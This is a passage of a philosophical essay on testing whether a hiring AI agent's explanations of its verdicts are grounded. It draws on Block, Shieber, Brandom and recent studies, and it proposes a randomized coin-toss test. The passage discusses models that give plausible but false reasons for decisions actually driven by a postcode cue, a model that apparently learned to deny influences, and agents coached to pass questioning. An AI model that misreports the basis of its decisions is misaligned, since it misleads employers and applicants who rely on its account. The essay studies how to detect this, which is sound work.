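The same method would work for a machine that screens applicants. The programmers write a verdict for every possible application and an answer to every possible question about it. Suppose they are prejudiced against one district but honest about it, so wherever the postcode decided a verdict, they write "your postcode" as the explanation. The machine would report that it used the postcode and not age, and it would predict its own verdicts perfectly. Its explanations would even be faithful, because changing the postcode would change the verdict.

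The machine's explanations wouldn't be grounded in its verdicts, however, because it looks up the two separately. If someone rewrote the stored verdicts so that only experience counted, the machine would still give the postcode as its reason. The explanations match the original verdicts only because the same people wrote both. In principle, an agent could therefore pass adversarial questioning even if its explanations didn't depend on how it made its decisions.

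Block considers the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. Assuming $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation, he calculates $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation. But the employer wants to know what kind of system rejected her applicant, not what intelligence is, so she can disregard any system that couldn't physically exist.

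### Why a short test rules out the table

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, defends the Turing test against Block's objection by appealing to the size of Block's machine. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering unpredictable questions. The chance of error is small and shrinks as the questions continue.

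In Shieber's example, the prover claims that two large graphs (networks of points joined by lines) differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one at random, scrambles it and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, the prover can work out the answer. If they have the same structure, the scrambled graph could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right $k$ times in a row is $1/2^k$.

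A Turing test isn't a formal proof of this kind, but Shieber argues that it works in a similar way. Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, and a judge tests it on $k$ of them, chosen at random. The probability that it handles more than three quarters of the sample is less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

A machine that can't handle at least half of all conversations has about a 1 in 500 chance of doing well on a random sample of 100, and about a 1 in $10^{27}$ chance on a sample of 1,000. So a machine that does well on a large random sample can almost certainly handle at least half of all conversations, including the ones nobody tried. If it works by looking up answers, it must have stored every conversation it can handle.

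Shieber then calculates how much it would have to store. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character about doubles the number of plausible conversations. A table with a capacity of $C$ bits can therefore cover conversations of up to about

$$\log_2 C$$

characters. To get the largest possible $C$, he divides the accessible universe into the smallest cells that physics seems to allow and assumes that each could store one bit. That gives at most $10^{184}$ bits, which he rounds up to $10^{200}$. The logarithm is about 670, so a table as large as the universe would fail after some 670 characters, or 140 words. People speak that many words in less than a minute. If the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, the table would still fail after about 800 words.

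*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* makes a similar calculation for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and gets $10^{400}$ entries. This figure counts every possible string of words, most of them gibberish, whereas Shieber's method in effect counts only plausible English. No computer could store a table of either size.

A language model can store far less information than the universe can. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained models on random data, which a model can learn only by memorising, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at the same rate it could hold about $10^{13}$ bits. By Shieber's formula, a table of that size would cover conversations of about 43 characters, or nine words, which is shorter than many of the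 employer's questions.

The largest model Morris and colleagues tested had only 1.5 billion parameters, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from several studies. But the rate hardly matters here, because doubling the capacity adds only one character.

Limited capacity also seems to make models memorise less. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise it until they are full, then start learning general patterns. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic used for hours on a clock. The network first memorised examples, then developed a general method and removed the memorised answers.

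Shieber's argument applies only if the judge can ask about anything. If every application were a form with ten yes-or-no boxes and the employer had 100 standard questions, a table of 102,400 answers would cover everything and fit on a phone. The employer therefore has to use varied applications and questions that nobody could have listed in advance. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give the answer to 13 × 12.

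The argument also rules out only a complete table. Block suggests that a small table might do as well as most people with the help of some tricks, like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", this program might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) requires that the table be exhaustive and not depend on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That is a fair rule for the philosophical debate, but the employer has more reason to worry about the tricks. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's objection, and that another objection might succeed.

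### Coaching and good guesses

If developers trained an agent of ordinary size on the test, it could pass without tracking what its decisions were based on. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the program was prepared for. The transcript impresses outsiders but shows nothing about the program's general ability. Similarly, an agent trained on hundreds of questions about postcodes, gender and age could learn when its developers expect it to admit that one of these influenced a decision.

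The employer can rule out prepared answers by testing factors that an examiner chose at random after the training ended and kept secret. For example, the agent might have to say whether its verdict depended on the font of the résumé or the applicant's choice of referee. If it admits these influences when they are real and denies them when they aren't, prepared answers can't explain its success. If it does well on postcodes but badly on fonts, prepared answers can probably explain the good results on postcodes. Training alone is no reason to dismiss a good result, because an agent may learn a general ability from it.

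The agent might also infer its reasons from the transcript, which is harder to rule out. A capable agent could work out from the advertisement, the résumé and the verdict what probably decided the case, and defend that conclusion intelligently. The agent may have done only this in the combined test, where a different model with the same history scored almost as well.

To tell inference from self-knowledge, researchers could use the two trained copies proposed earlier, which reject the same applicant for different reasons. Shieber's graph example suggests adding a secret coin toss, so that the chance of passing by luck is known. Nobody seems to have run the following test on a hiring agent:

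1. The researchers toss a coin in secret. If it lands heads, they train a copy of the agent to reject people for a certain postcode. If it lands tails, they train it to reject people for too little experience. The training examples contain only applications and verdicts.
2. They start a new conversation and give the copy an applicant whom both rules reject, with its reasoning trace turned off.
3. They ask the copy which of the two factors decided the case, and press it on its answer.
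4. They ask a different model the same question about the same documents and verdict.
5. They repeat all this with 20 copies, tossing the coin again for each.

A model that relies only on the documents should be right about half the time. The chance of guessing all 20 correctly is less than one in a million, and the chance of guessing 17 or more correctly is about 0.13 per cent. If the copies got 17 or more right and the other model got about half right, the copies' reports would contain information that the documents don't.

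Even this result would leave one doubt about grounding, because training a copy to reject people for a postcode might make it more likely to write "postcode" in answer to any question about hiring. The researchers can check by asking the copy why another employer rejected an applicant. If it answers "postcode" there too, its report about itself is probably only a habit. If it doesn't, they would have to look inside the network for a shared cause of the decision and the report, as Atkinson and colleagues did.

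An agent might also get its answers from elsewhere. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so he seems brilliant without thinking about the game. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests by sending each judge's messages to the other. An agent with tools could pass the employer's question to a program that reruns the application with a new postcode and reports the result. Its answers would be accurate and useful to the employer, but they would be evidence about the whole system rather than the model, so the employer would have to turn off the tools to learn about the model.

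### The argument from failing

People also argue in the other direction, from an agent's failure under questioning:

1. A system that reasons can say why it reached its decisions.
2. The agent can't say why it reached its decisions.
3. The agent therefore doesn't reason.

People who confabulate are counterexamples to the first premise. The shoppers who praised nonexistent differences between identical stockings could not say why they had chosen the rightmost pair, but nobody concludes that they were unable to reason. A defender of the premise could answer that the shoppers' choice involved no reasoning. That may be true, but then a false explanation from the agent would also show only that it hadn't reasoned about this applicant in the way it described.

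Skilled people often can't put into words what they do. An experienced chess player may see that a move is strong before being able to say why, and a recruiter may be good at spotting applicants who will soon leave without knowing what gives them away. Compared with these examples, someone who sees lightning and concludes that thunder will follow is harder to describe as recognizing a pattern rather than reasoning. The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, uses the lightning example to show that people can make an inference correctly without any specifically logical skill and without having stated the rule "if there is lightning, there will be thunder". Musser (2011), in *Articulating Animals*, argues that animals too can make inferences without making them explicit.

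The clearest counterexample is a correct proof whose author is wrong about how she found it. A mathematician might say the idea came to her while she was sketching knots, when in fact she had half remembered a colleague's lecture. She can still defend every line of the proof and explain why the theorem is true, even though she cannot say what led her to the proof. The same would be true of a model that found a proof and then made up a story about how it found it.

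Failure under questioning is still some evidence, mainly about the agent's reports. Before concluding that those reports are uninformative, the employer should check that the agent could still read its reasoning trace and consider whether it has learned to deny things, as Gemma 3 27B apparently had.

A wrong report can also be informative. Someone who knew that a model reported the opposite of its real preferences, as some of Atkinson and colleagues' smaller models tended to, could reverse the reports to learn its preferences. False explanations therefore confirm the empty-report claim only if the employer also finds that the explanations don't vary with the basis.

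Passing a well-designed test is therefore stronger evidence than failing one. An agent with no information about the basis for its decisions would almost never get 17 of the 20 coin tosses right, but an agent with that information could still fail for many reasons.

### Brandom's parrot

The mathematician can justify her theorem but can't explain how she discovered it. Brandom's work helps explain why these are separate abilities.

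He asks what distinguishes a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red from a person who says the same thing on the same occasions. Both respond reliably to red things, and so does a suitable photocell. Even iron responds differently to different surroundings, rusting in some and not in others. An answer has to explain what it means for the person to understand the words when the parrot doesn't.

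Brandom takes his answer from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. The person can use "That's red" in what they call the game of giving and asking for reasons. She knows that it follows from "That's scarlet", implies "That's coloured" and is incompatible with "That's green". The parrot makes no such connections. For Brandom, understanding a concept means being able to tell, in practice, what follows from it and what it follows from, so nobody could understand only one concept.

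Brandom adds in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation* that a person who makes a claim commits herself to it. Other people can ask her to back it up, and she can use it as a reason for further claims.

Brandom's parrot responds to red things but doesn't connect "red" with other words, whereas the "stochastic parrot", a model trained only on text, has learned many such connections without ever encountering a red thing. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that such a model may fit "hyper-inferentialism", the view that inferential connections between sentences are enough for meaning. Brandom's own "strong" inferentialism also includes the circumstances in which people make a claim without inferring it, such as when they see something red. The paper says that models trained on both images and text could fit this version.

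An agent that could give and assess reasons would not be a parrot in Brandom's sense. Bender and Koller could still say that it had no access to meaning, but anyone who thinks inferential connections are enough for meaning would count the same performance as evidence of understanding.

### Defending a decision and reporting its cause

"Why did you reject her?" can be a request to justify the decision or to report what caused it. Brandom complains that philosophers before Kant often confused questions about the origin of ideas with questions about their justification. Scoring both kinds of answer together in a test of the agent can repeat this confusion.

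The employer tests the agent's justification by asking what follows from it. If the agent says that two years' experience is too little, it should agree that another applicant with two years and nothing more to offer should also be rejected, and that inviting someone with one year's experience would be hard to reconcile with this reason. If she points out that the advertisement specified only two years, the agent should withdraw the reason or find a better one. The agent can do all this without knowing what caused the verdict, just as a barrister can defend a decision that somebody else made. A different model that had read the file could do it too.

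The employer tests the agent's report by changing the application and running the agent again. The result doesn't depend on how well the agent argues. If the postcode decided the case, the agent's report that experience decided it is false, even if its argument about experience is excellent.

An agent may therefore pass one test and fail the other. For example, an agent that rejected an applicant for her postcode passes only the test of justification if it makes a thorough, consistent case for requiring five years' experience. The studies of hidden bias suggest this is a real risk, because models in those studies gave plausible arguments for decisions that a cue had changed.

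Suppose instead that the agent says "her postcode" exactly when the postcode decided the verdict, but can't say why a postcode should matter or see that its answer conflicts with the employer's policy on discrimination. It would respond to its own decisions as Brandom's parrot responds to red things. Brandom says his requirement applies even to reports about one's own current mental states, so he wouldn't count the agent's response as a claim. An employer checking whether its hiring was fair would still learn more from this agent than from the one that argued well.

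An agent with both abilities could warn people not to rely on a verdict it was still inclined to give, which neither ability would allow alone. Brandom retells Sellars's story of John, who sells ties in a shop where new electric lights incline him to call some blue ties green. When John discovers this, he learns to say that such a tie "looks green", which expresses his inclination without committing him to the claim. Similarly, an agent that knew its verdict depended on a postcode, and understood that a postcode was a bad reason, could tell the employer, "I'm inclined to reject this applicant, but you shouldn't rely on my verdict."

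There is a little evidence on how well models keep track of their commitments. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) analysed one short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, treating its position as a set of commitments. Muhammad then pushed the model towards morally loaded language and told it to assume a research finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it did not clearly take back what it had said. One answer from one model is very limited evidence, but the test is worth copying because models often apologise under pressure while keeping their original claim. The employer could ask the agent to list which of its earlier statements it still stands by.

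Some philosophers would not accept any test result as evidence that a model gives reasons. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that models can report some of their internal states, but says this shows only that the states and the reports are causally connected. On his view, to give a reason, a speaker must belong to a practice in which other people can challenge it, sanction it and hold it to its commitments. He concludes that "no behavioral evidence" could establish that a model belongs to such a practice, because membership depends on the speaker's position rather than its abilities.

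Fenoglio is right that a grounded report needn't be a justification, as the agent that says "her postcode" illustrates. But if success under questioning can't show that an agent has the position he describes, failure can't show that the agent lacks it either, so someone who holds his view can't use an agent's bad explanations to support that view. The employer also doesn't need to decide whether the agent has this position to test whether it draws the right conclusions from its reasons. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems this position.

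Who answers for a claim still matters in practice. Sparrow et al. (2025), who also draw on Brandom, argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if machines can't be held responsible, people can treat their outputs as reasons for belief only under limited conditions. When a human recruiter explains a rejection, the employer can rely partly on the recruiter's responsibility for telling the truth. When an agent explains one, the employer needs evidence that the agent's reports are reliable, much as she would with a measuring instrument, and she remains responsible for the decision.

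The table shows how each combination of results affects the three parrot claims. It applies to tests that used unfamiliar cases and ruled out coaching and inference from the transcript. A justification counts as good if it stays consistent through a long series of questions and changes when someone refutes part of it.

| Result | No meaning | Recombination only | Empty self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
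| Good justification; faithful and grounded report | Still defensible, unless inferential connections are enough for meaning | Strong evidence against it | False for this kind of decision |
| Good justification; report unfaithful or not grounded | Still defensible, unless inferential connections are enough for meaning | Strong evidence against it | Supported for this kind of decision, but only if the reports don't vary with the basis |
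| Poor justification; faithful and grounded report | Little evidence either way, since a gauge can report without understanding | Little evidence either way, since the cue that swayed the decision could also select a stock phrase | False for this kind of decision |
| Poor justification; report unfaithful or not grounded | Slight support at most, since the failure may have nothing to do with meaning | Weak support, since a system that reasons can also argue badly | Supported for this kind of decision, but only if the reports don't vary with the basis |
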